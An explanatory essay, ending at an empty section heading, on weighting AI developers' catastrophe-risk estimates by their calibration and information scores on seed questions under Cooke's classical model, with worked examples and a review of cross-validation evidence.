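# Weighting AI developers' risk estimates by their accuracy on questions with known answers

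## Why score AI developers before combining their risk estimates?

Structured expert judgment is a set of methods for decisions that must be made before the science is settled, such as how to plan for a restless volcano or a leak from a nuclear plant. An analyst asks several experts for probabilities and combines their answers by explicit rules. In one of these methods, the classical model that Roger Cooke published in 1991, the experts first answer questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers. The estimates of those who do well then count for more in the combined result. One proposal would extend the method to AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies disagree about how likely their next step is to end in catastrophe, and somebody may have to decide whether to let them take it.

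### One outcome, several deciders

Any of several companies could, without asking the others, hand its AI systems most of the work of designing their successors. Nobody could undo that step. Many people in the industry fear that such systems would improve faster than anyone could follow and that people would permanently lose control of them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a company may fall behind if it slows down or lose control if it presses ahead.

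Letting each company follow its own estimate is risky even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several agents can each launch something that affects all the others, and each goes by its own judgment, somebody launches it more often than is best. The most optimistic agent in effect decides for everyone, and that agent is the most likely to be too optimistic. Suppose a step is too dangerous, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

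A regulator, or a body the developers set up together, could act on one combined estimate instead. It would have to decide how much weight to give each developer's estimate.

### How far apart the published figures are

In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans within a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports much lower estimates from a standing panel of AI experts that the institute surveys. The panel gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

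| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | The same | By 2050 | 2% |

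The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so the probabilities do not measure the same thing. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. Some estimates also change when other sources repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute gives Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but in Axios' account he gave no deadline and spoke only of things going very badly. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) changes Hubinger's "decade" to "by 2030".

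Some of the disagreement remains after all this. The panel's outcome, AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, includes extinction, so Hubinger's probability for it must be at least as high as his probability of extinction. That puts him above 10% by about 2036, while the panel is at 2% by 2050. Spread evenly over the years, those are roughly 1% a year and less than 0.1% a year. Different guesses about how fast AI will improve don't fully explain the gap. The institute also asked its panel to assume that AI would match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The survey report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, says this raised the median expert's estimate to 5% by 2050, which is still well below Hubinger's.

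People at a single company can sound just as far apart. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" in July 2026 and declined to give a number or range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. These are personal remarks, whereas weighting developers would require estimates that the companies themselves stand behind, and the place to look for those is their published risk reports.

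### What it takes to score a forecast

"Very low" and "meaningful risk" are compatible with almost any outcome. A probability forecast puts a number on a stated event, but that alone isn't enough to score it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock required forecasters to tie a forecast to an objective measure, then set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is a poor plan when the forecast is the death of all humans. A decade without catastrophe would also barely distinguish a forecaster who gave catastrophe a 1% chance from one who gave it 10%, because they had given that outcome probabilities of 99% and 90%.

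The classical model gets around this by using two kinds of question. The target question is the one the decision depends on, here the probability of catastrophe, and nobody can check its answer in time. A seed question is one whose answer the analyst already knows or will know soon, and the analyst scores the experts only on seed questions. Harford makes a related but tentative point about AI disasters, that smaller losses of money or life are observable and might tell us something about larger ones. The case for scoring developers depends on transfer, which means that accuracy on seed questions carries over to target questions.

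Seed questions usually ask for a quantity, and the expert answers with quantiles, which are values that the quantity has a stated probability of falling below. For example, an expert asked what cybercrime losses the FBI will report for 2026 might give $20 billion, $28 billion and $45 billion as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. (The FBI reported nearly $21 billion for 2025.) That expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the figure will be below $20 billion, a 50% chance that it will be below $28 billion, and a 5% chance that it will be above $45 billion.

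Answers of this sort have to be judged in batches, because a single one can hardly be wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur. For quantiles, the true values of twenty quantities should fall about once below the expert's lowest value, nine times between the lowest and the middle, nine times between the middle and the highest, and once above the highest. If eight of the twenty fall outside the lowest and highest values, the expert has been overconfident. An expert can also be well calibrated but useless by giving enormously wide ranges, so the classical model also scores how narrow the distributions are. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) compactly restates how the two scores are multiplied to give a weight.

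If experts gain influence by scoring well, they have a reason to give the answers that score best, even if they don't believe them. A proper scoring rule removes that reason because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event is 10% likely. If the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome (counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not), the expected penalty is 0.090 for reporting 10% and 0.096 for reporting 2%, so the honest report is better. If the penalty is the gap without the square, the expected penalty is 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.116 for reporting 2%. The second rule rewards people for understating small risks, which makes it a poor choice for weighting risk estimates. Researchers disagree about whether the classical model's scoring is proper. Its authors say its weights are proper in the long run,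 over many questions, while Calleo cites critics who say the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

### What the weights do

The classical model combines experts through a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probabilities or distributions. Suppose developer A gives catastrophe a 20% chance and developer B gives it 1%:

Weights of 0.5 and 0.5: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%  
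Weights of 0.1 and 0.9: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

A rule that blocks any step with a risk above 5% would stop the step under equal weights but allow it under the unequal ones, even though neither developer has changed its estimate. In this kind of pool, a high estimate also has a large effect even at a low weight. A's weight would have to fall to about one twentieth to bring the combined figure below 2%. Overruling a worried developer therefore requires very strong evidence that its record is poor.

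Shendruk argues that estimates of extinction risk from AI have no data behind them, because AI has never caused an extinction, and that pooling baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. This is a fair complaint about a plain average, which doesn't test whether any of the contributors know anything. Scoring tries to test that, but nobody has yet done it for AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on the technical side of AI risk, lists calibration against known outcomes as an unresolved challenge. It adds that groups of human experts diverge so much that even the human baseline is uncertain.

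### Three aims in combining experts

Whether a set of weights is good depends on the purpose of the combined estimate. Cooke and Goossens (2008) distinguish three such purposes in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*.

The first, which they call census, is a survey of how views are distributed across an expert community. Their example comes from US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance on earthquake hazards. If one member of a panel of five holds a view rare in the wider field, the analyst may give that member a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. The expert panel's 2% is close to a census figure. By this standard, a lone alarmed developer would get little weight if few specialists agreed with it, however good its record.

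Political consensus weights experts by the interests they represent. In practice, the organiser chooses the same number of experts from each stakeholder group and weights all the experts equally, as the European Union and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in joint studies of the consequences of nuclear accidents.

Under rational consensus, the group agrees on a method before anyone knows what result it will give. Members need not adopt the result as their own belief, but a member who wants to withdraw afterwards has to show that the method broke a necessary condition that nobody had mentioned before. Harm to the member's own interests is not a valid reason. This is a demanding promise for companies because the combined estimate may block one of their products, which is why they should make it before they know the estimate.

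Cooke and Goossens allow a method to claim rational consensus only if it meets four conditions. Scrutability means that reviewers can examine all the data and tools, including the experts' names and assessments, and can reproduce the results. The open literature on the Delft studies does not link names to answers, but this would give little protection to a handful of well-known companies. Empirical control means checking the experts' numbers against facts, which requires seed questions. Neutrality means that the method encourages experts to state their true opinions, which is why proper scoring rules are of interest. Fairness means not prejudging any expert, so a developer with a reputation for alarm or recklessness is treated like the rest until the results are in.

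Giving rival developers equal weights satisfies fairness and is also practical, because there is no test to dispute and no company is told it did badly. But it strongly resembles political consensus, since each company has a financial stake in the answer and gets its share of the weight for being an interested party, whatever its record. The result then depends on which companies are included. Adding a third developer that also says 1% to the example above would lower the equally weighted figure from 10.5% to 7.3%, even though no one had learned anything about AI. Cooke and Goossens point out that an analyst can score any combination on the seed questions, including the simple average. Equal weighting would have evidence behind it if the average did well on such a test.

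Scoring developers requires suitable seed questions. Cooke and Goossens ask whether the people who need the answer would judge performance on the seeds relevant to performance on the target question. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because studies indicate that skill at them does not predict skill in an expert's own field. The subject must also have experts, which rules out questions such as the inclinations of a god. Expert judgment is unnecessary for quantities that have already been measured, such as the speed of light. The method suits cases between these extremes, such as the toxicity of a substance for humans, where researchers will not run the decisive experiment but have measurements from other species. Shendruk would say that extinction from AI, like the inclinations of a god, is a subject without experts. Those who want to score developers must argue that it is more like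 toxicity, and that observed AI failures and smaller losses can serve the same purpose as the animal data.

If they cannot make that case, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on rational consensus and pursuing one of the other two goals instead. A regulator could then still weight every developer equally, or weight each by how widely specialists share its view, but it could not claim that the resulting percentage had passed a test.

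## How does Cooke's classical model turn answers into weights?

In the classical model, an expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Cooke and Goossens explain that the model is called "classical" because the calibration score comes from classical hypothesis testing. Suppose a regulator asks three developers for the probability that their next step will end in catastrophe, and A says 1%, B says 0.1% and C says 5%. The regulator also asks each of them ten seed questions.

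### Three quantiles for each question

Experts answer each question with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, as in the cybercrime forecast of $20 billion, $28 billion and $45 billion. Some studies add the 25% and 75% quantiles. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend starting with practice questions, because people find it hard to put their uncertainty into numbers.

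The model treats every quantity as continuous, so the three values have to differ, which is awkward for small counts. Hanea and Nane imagine asking an expert how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If the expert's median is one, the only lower whole number is zero, and a 5% quantile of zero implies a 5% chance that the number of diseased reefs is negative. A question about how many serious AI incidents will happen next month could have the same problem. Questions about large or finely measured quantities, such as money lost, don't.

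### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. By choosing them, the expert assigns the intervals probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) of containing the true value. The analyst then counts how many true values fell in each interval.

| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in ten questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
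| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

B gave each of its ten ranges a 90% chance of containing the true value, but only four did. All ten of C's ranges contained the true value. They may be slightly too wide, but an expert with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would also get all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The calibration score measures how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to get a record as bad as B's by chance. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) illustrates this with a simpler test that counts only misses. If an expert's 90% ranges are accurate, there is a 7% chance of three or more misses in ten, a 1% chance of four or more, and a 0.2% chance of five or more. The classical model tests all four intervals together, so it also detects bad medians. An expert with counts of (1, 8, 0, 1) has two misses, like A, but scores 0.007 because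 nine of the ten true values were below the expert's medians.

To calculate the score, the analyst first turns the counts into shares. A's counts become s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The distance between s and p is their relative information, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

I(s|p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The analyst then multiplies by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions, because the same mismatch is stronger evidence when it persists over more questions. For A this gives:

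2N·I(s|p) = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.1386 − 0.0942) = 0.89

The same calculation gives 15.01 for B and 2.11 for C.

If an expert's probabilities are accurate and the questions are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. (The four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely.) The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as the one observed. It is 0.83 for A, 0.002 for B and 0.55 for C.

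This score is a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are accurate, so a high value is good. Researchers usually hope for a p-value below 0.05 so that they can reject a hypothesis. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, says that the score measures how well the data support the hypothesis and is not meant for rejecting experts.

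A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because an interval can't contain half a true value. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with so few questions. Working through every possible set of counts gives exact probabilities of 1.00 for A and 0.74 for C. Scores also tend to fall as the number of questions grows, because a longer test exposes smaller errors. To compare experts from studies with different numbers of questions, analysts keep each expert's shares but use the smaller N in the formula for both.

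Differences between two good scores can mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges on ten questions. One had counts of (1, 4, 4, 1) and scored 0.83. The other gave different medians on four questions, and all four were exactly right. The model puts a true value that equals the median into the lower interval, so the second expert had counts of (1, 6, 2, 1) and scored only 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that calibration scores should be used to separate good experts from clearly bad ones, not to rank the good ones. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so the second expert would get roughly half the weight of the first despite making better guesses.

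The assumption that the questions are independent can also fail. If all ten questions were about cybercrime in different countries, one global crime wave could push every true value above the experts' medians. Calleo simulated experts whose probabilities were accurate and found that 2.9% of them scored below 0.05 on ten independent questions, compared with 14.3% on ten strongly related ones.

Real experts do much worse than either group. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% were below 0.05. Some of these scores could be low because the questions within a study were related. But even if the questions in each study carried only half as much information as the test assumes, 52.5% of the experts would still score below 0.05. A regulator should therefore be prepared for all the developers to score badly.

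### The information score

The information score measures how concentrated each expert's distributions are, compared with a background distribution that is the same for everyone.

The analyst starts with the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, if it is known. Following the overshoot rule, the analyst then extends this interval at each end by a fixed percentage of its length, usually 10%. Suppose that for cybercrime losses the lowest quantile anyone gave is $20 billion, the highest is $60 billion, and the true figure is $32 billion. The interval is $40 billion long, so the extended range is $16 billion to $64 billion. The background distribution is usually uniform, which means it spreads probability evenly over this range.

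Three quantiles don't fully determine a distribution. The analyst completes it by spreading the stated probability evenly within each interval, which adds as little as possible to what the expert said. For the forecast of $20 billion, $28 billion and $45 billion, the result looks like this:

| Interval | Expert's probability | Background probability |
|---|---|---|
| $16–20 billion | 5% | 8.3% |
| $20–28 billion | 45% | 16.7% |
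| $28–45 billion | 45% | 35.4% |
| $45–64 billion | 5% | 39.6% |

The information score for the question is the relative information between these two columns. For each interval, the analyst multiplies the expert's probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the background probability, then adds the four results to get 0.43. An expert whose distribution matched the background would score zero. If this expert moved both outer quantiles halfway towards the median, to $24 billion and $36.5 billion, the score would rise to 1.00. The expert's overall information score is the average over all the seed questions.

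An expert can give a wide 90% range and still get a high information score. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, and so do quantiles of 15, 17 and 75. The second range is three times as wide, but the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's information score depends partly on other people's choices. If one developer gives an extreme quantile, the shared range stretches and the other developers look more informative. A larger overshoot also makes all the experts look more informative and shrinks the relative differences between them, so analysts can't compare information scores across studies. Analysts also have to choose the background distribution. When the answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane advise a log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold increase the same probability. Answers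 to questions about computing power could well span that much.

### From scores to weights

Suppose the information scores are 0.5 for A, 2.0 for B and 0.8 for C, and the calibration cut-off is 0.05. The weight of each developer above the cut-off is its calibration score times its information score, divided by the sum of these products for all developers above the cut-off.

| Developer | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
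|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.828 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.485 |
| B | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| C | 0.550 | 0.8 | 0.440 | 0.515 |

B is four times as informative as A, but this barely helps. Even without a cut-off, B would get only 0.4% of the weight. The reason is that calibration scores fall extremely fast as misses accumulate, while information scores change slowly. With ten questions and the misses split evenly between high and low, the calibration score falls like this:

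| Misses in ten questions | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.000005 |

Halving the width of the cybercrime forecast added less than 0.6 to its information score. B would need an information score of about 229 to match A's product. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 experts, and the highest information score was 3.81. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. In one study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45.

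This is intentional, because narrow ranges that miss the truth are misleading. The information score mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are both reasonably well calibrated, such as A and C. C has the lower calibration score but gets slightly more weight because its distributions are more concentrated.

This example uses a fixed cut-off of 0.05, but in a real study the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and combines the experts who score at least that high. The analyst then scores each combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. For the three developers, a cut-off of 0.0018 would keep everyone, 0.550 would keep A and C, and 0.828 would keep only A. Finding the best of these would require every quantile the developers gave, but the example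 specifies only the counts.

The search for the best cut-off often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight. In the Great Lakes study, seven of the nine experts received none. Hanea and Nane respond that "weight zero does not mean value zero", because the remaining experts usually contribute the same knowledge and everyone's quantiles still help to set the ranges. This defence is weaker for B, because its estimate of 0.1% is far below the other two. A company in B's position would receive no weight in the combined estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and could not expect its rivals' estimates to reflect its view.

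An analyst could skip the scores and search directly for the weights that make the combined distribution perform best on the seeds. Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data and found that the resulting weights often had little to do with how well each expert had done. In one of their studies, on office rents, combining the best-calibrated portfolio manager with the third-best would have produced a higher score than using the best alone, but it would have given the second-best manager no weight. The cut-off prevents this because any expert who is better calibrated than an included one is also included.

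The weights described so far are global weights, so an expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights use the expert's information score for the particular question instead of the average. Suppose C is unsure about one question and gives a wide range, with an information score of 0.2, while A's score stays at 0.5. C's weight on that question falls from 0.515 to 0.21. Item weights can also be calculated for target questions about quantities, since the information score doesn't require the true answer. They let experts reduce their own influence on questions where they know less, but only if they can tell which questions those are. Cooke and Goossens say that analysts use global weights unless item weights do markedly better.

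### Combining the distributions

The linear pool takes the weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. The result differs from an average of their quantiles, by a large amount when experts disagree. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and on a scale from 0 to 100 one gives quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 while the other gives 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the quantiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, a range as narrow as each expert's own and centred on values that both thought unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives about 6, 35 and 59, a range that covers both views.

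No theorem guarantees that the performance-weighted pool will score better than the equally weighted one. Cooke and Goossens use the results of past studies to judge whether it does.

### What the scoring rule guarantees

A proper scoring rule, such as the squared penalty, normally rewards honesty on each forecast separately. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls such a rule strictly proper if the honest report has a higher expected score than any other.

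The classical model offers a weaker guarantee. Its weights are "asymptotically strictly proper for average probabilities". "Average probabilities" means that honesty is rewarded over the whole set of answers, because the calibration score uses only the overall share of true values in each interval. "Asymptotically" means that the guarantee holds once there are enough questions, but the number is unspecified.

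Cooke and Goossens explain the property with a thought experiment. An expert gives quantiles for a large number of quantities and then learns how the scoring works. The expert cannot change the values but can relabel them, for instance by calling the lowest value a 10% quantile instead of a 5% quantile. The expert gets the highest expected weight by choosing the labels that match his or her real beliefs.

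Cooke's proof assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent, with the same interval probabilities for each. Suppose the expert expects 20% of the true values to fall below the lowest quantile but claims 5%. As questions accumulate, the expert should expect the observed share to approach 20%. The distance I(s|p) then approaches a value above zero, so 2N·I(s|p) keeps growing with N. Eventually the calibration score is almost certain to fall below the cut-off, and the expected weight goes to zero. If the expert reports honestly, the statistic keeps its chi-square distribution however many questions there are. The expected calibration score then stays close to 0.5, even if scores below the cut-off count as zero. As long as information scores stay within fixed positive limits, a high one can't keep the dishonest report's expected weight from going to zero.

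Ten questions may be too few for this argument to apply. The guarantee also doesn't cover individual answers. An expert can offset overconfidence on some questions with excessively wide ranges on others, and the overall counts may still look right. This leaves room for strategic answers, and Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest about each variable. Cooke and Goossens knew about rules that score each variable separately but considered them unsuitable for setting weights.

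### Applying the weights to catastrophe

The regulator can now combine the three estimates of catastrophe:

Equal weights: (1% + 0.1% + 5%) / 3 = 2.0%  
Performance weights: 0.485 × 1% + 0 × 0.1% + 0.515 × 5% = 3.1%

The performance-weighted estimate is higher because B had the lowest estimate and did badly on the seeds. Almost all of the change comes from leaving B out, since a plain average of A and C is 3.0%. Using exact probabilities instead of the chi-square approximation would change the result only slightly, to 3.2%. A different cut-off could change it much more. If the search had picked 0.828, only A would have counted and the combined estimate would have been 1%.

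Applying these weights to probabilities of catastrophe goes a step beyond the quantile scoring. The developers earned their weights by giving quantiles for quantities, whereas catastrophe is an event that either happens or does not. The arithmetic is sound, because a linear pool can average the probabilities of events as well as whole distributions. But we lack evidence that someone who gives good quantiles for cybercrime losses also gives good probabilities for rare events. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two kinds of question. They see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

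Cooke's method has a separate version for events. Experts sort events into probability bins, such as 0% to 10%, and the analyst checks how many events in each bin happened. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, identified only a couple of real applications. One obstacle is that this version needs many questions. They quote a rule of thumb that each bin should have at least four expected occurrences and four expected non-occurrences. By that rule, a bin centred on 5% needs 80 events, and all ten bins together need 288.

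The regulator could instead treat catastrophe as a quantity and ask how many people AI will kill by 2030. But a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one that puts it at 0.1% would both place their 95% quantile well below a catastrophic number of deaths. Above that quantile, the model spreads the last 5% of probability evenly up to the end of the range. The chance of catastrophe in the combined distribution would then depend mostly on where the range ends. To avoid this, the regulator would have to ask for much higher quantiles, such as 99% and 99.9%, and ten seed questions would hardly test those.

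## Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights usually score better than equal weights, even on questions that weren't used to set them, because they give narrower distributions. Equal weights are slightly better calibrated, and the best guesses from the two methods are almost equally accurate. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and critics dispute what it proves.

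### The Delft panels

Cooke and Goossens published the first large body of evidence in 2008. Their Delft database covers 45 expert panels on subjects including nuclear safety, volcanoes, flood defences, banking and infectious disease. The 521 experts gave more than 67,000 probability distributions. The studies were real applications, commissioned by clients who accepted the results.

For each panel, Cooke and Goossens compared the combined scores (calibration times information) of the performance-weighted distribution, the equally weighted distribution and the best single expert. Performance weights outscored both alternatives in 27 panels. In another 15, one expert received all the weight, so the performance-weighted distribution was the same as the best expert's. The best expert outscored both alternatives in two panels, and equal weights did so in one.

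Performance weights had an unfair advantage in this comparison, because Cooke and Goossens scored them on the same seed questions they had used to set them. If ten people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the best of them will get 7.4 right on average, and an analyst who gives that person all the weight will seem to have found an expert. On ten new questions, the same person will get five right on average. Luck can't raise the score of equal weights in this way, because they don't depend on the answers.

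The search for the best cut-off adds to this advantage. One possible cut-off keeps only the best-calibrated expert, so the chosen combination can't score lower than that expert on the seeds. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up.

Equal weights still performed respectably. They were better calibrated than the best expert in 25 of the 45 panels, and their calibration score was 0.05 or lower in only seven. But they were more informative than the best expert in just two panels, because averaging the distributions of experts who disagree produces a wide distribution.

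### Tests on held-out questions

The ideal test would use the answers to the target questions, but these rarely arrive. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they hide some of the seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and score the combined distribution on the hidden ones.

In his 2008 critique, Clemen was the first to test performance weights on seed questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the removed one. He then pooled these predictions and compared them with those from equal weights. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about 21% of the time.

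*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews this test and the ones that followed. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied Clemen's procedure to 28 of the Delft studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant difference when they extended the work to 40 studies. Colson and Cooke point out that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software, and that some of their scores differ greatly from the published ones.

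Cooke also argues that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. An analyst who weights the experts by how well they predicted the tosses will weight them equally, for a combined probability of 50%. Now the analyst removes a toss that landed tails. The expert who expected heads did better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the other's weight, so the combined probability of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed toss. The same happens in reverse when the removed toss landed heads, so every removal shifts weight towards the expert who predicted the removed toss less well.

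The objection is fair, but the example also shows how unstable such weights can be, since a single toss moved one expert from half the weight to four fifths. Colson and Cooke say that in real studies, removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

Later tests hid more seeds at once. Cooke took the 13 Delft panels with at least 16 seeds, split the seeds in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every way of dividing the seeds in 62 studies. A study with ten seeds has 1,022 such divisions. Performance weights had the better combined score in 45 of the 62 studies. The true value was also closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one in 74% of about 75 million predictions. These predictions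 reuse the same seeds many times, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

Colson and Cooke then corrected some errors in Eggstaff's code and applied it to 33 newer studies. They hid 20% of the seeds in every possible way and averaged each method's combined scores on the hidden seeds. Performance weights had the higher average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seeds. Performance weights had the higher average in 42 of them.

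| Test | Seeds held out | Performance weights ahead of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | None | 44 of 45 studies |
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible division | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because many studies appear in more than one row and some of the studies are related. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the supplement to the 49-study paper, six of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies belonged to one evaluation of grants for enrolling American children in health insurance. Performance weights won in all six. Counting them as a single study leaves 21 wins out of 28, which would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the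 time.

The result also depends on how many seeds are used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke used only 20% of the seeds and hid the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 19 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance. They prefer to use 80%, with good reason, because weights based on a handful of questions are erratic and don't resemble those a real study would use. But this also means that a regulator with very few seeds shouldn't expect the same advantage.

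### Narrower ranges, slightly worse calibration

In the typical study among the 33, the combined score of performance weights was 3.36 times that of equal weights on the seed questions used to set the weights, and 1.44 times on held-out seed questions. Part of this drop occurs because performance weights lose the unfair advantage of being tested on the same questions that set them. The rest occurs because two or three held-out questions can't separate good calibration from bad as sharply as ten can. In the larger set of 49 studies, the typical ratio on held-out questions was 1.63.

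Performance weights do better on the combined score because their higher information score outweighs their lower calibration score. Cooke and colleagues report an average calibration score on held-out seeds of 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. In the 33 studies, the information score of performance weights was about double that of equal weights. Multiplying the calibration ratio of 0.8 by the information ratio of 2 gives 1.6, roughly the overall advantage of performance weights.

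These calibration scores can be roughly converted into how often the 90% ranges contain the true value. If each test uses two held-out questions and the combined medians are equally likely to be too high or too low, an average score of 0.54 corresponds to ranges that contain about 88% of the true values, and 0.43 to ranges that contain about 75%. Doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. So performance weights give ranges about half as wide as equal weights do, but those ranges contain the true value noticeably less than 90% of the time.

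Whether this is an improvement depends on what the ranges are for. Multiplying the two scores means that doubling the information score makes up for halving the calibration score, and someone else could reasonably weigh them differently. An engineer who has to design for everything inside the range may gain a lot from a narrower one, while someone who mainly worries that the true value will fall outside it may prefer equal weights. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the equally weighted distribution had a calibration score below 0.05 only once, although most individual experts score below that level. Equal weights are not fitted to the seed questions, so testing them on those questions doesn't inflate their score.

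The advantage also varied greatly between studies. On held-out seeds, the combined score of performance weights ranged from 0.44 times that of equal weights (in a study of surgical procedures) to 7.5 times (in a study of errors by flight crews). Colson and Cooke found no clear link between this ratio and the number of experts or seeds. It depended most on whether the panel included a good expert. The typical ratio was 1.54 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 where it was below. If every developer scored badly, a regulator would gain little by weighting their estimates by performance.

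Even when the method works on average, the weights in a particular study can depend heavily on which seeds are used. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds. They hid three seeds at a time, in all 560 possible ways. Eight experts received some weight in at least one trial, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any specific set of weights. If the experts were AI developers, hiding a different three questions could move a company from having no influence on the combined estimate to determining it entirely.

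### The accuracy of best guesses

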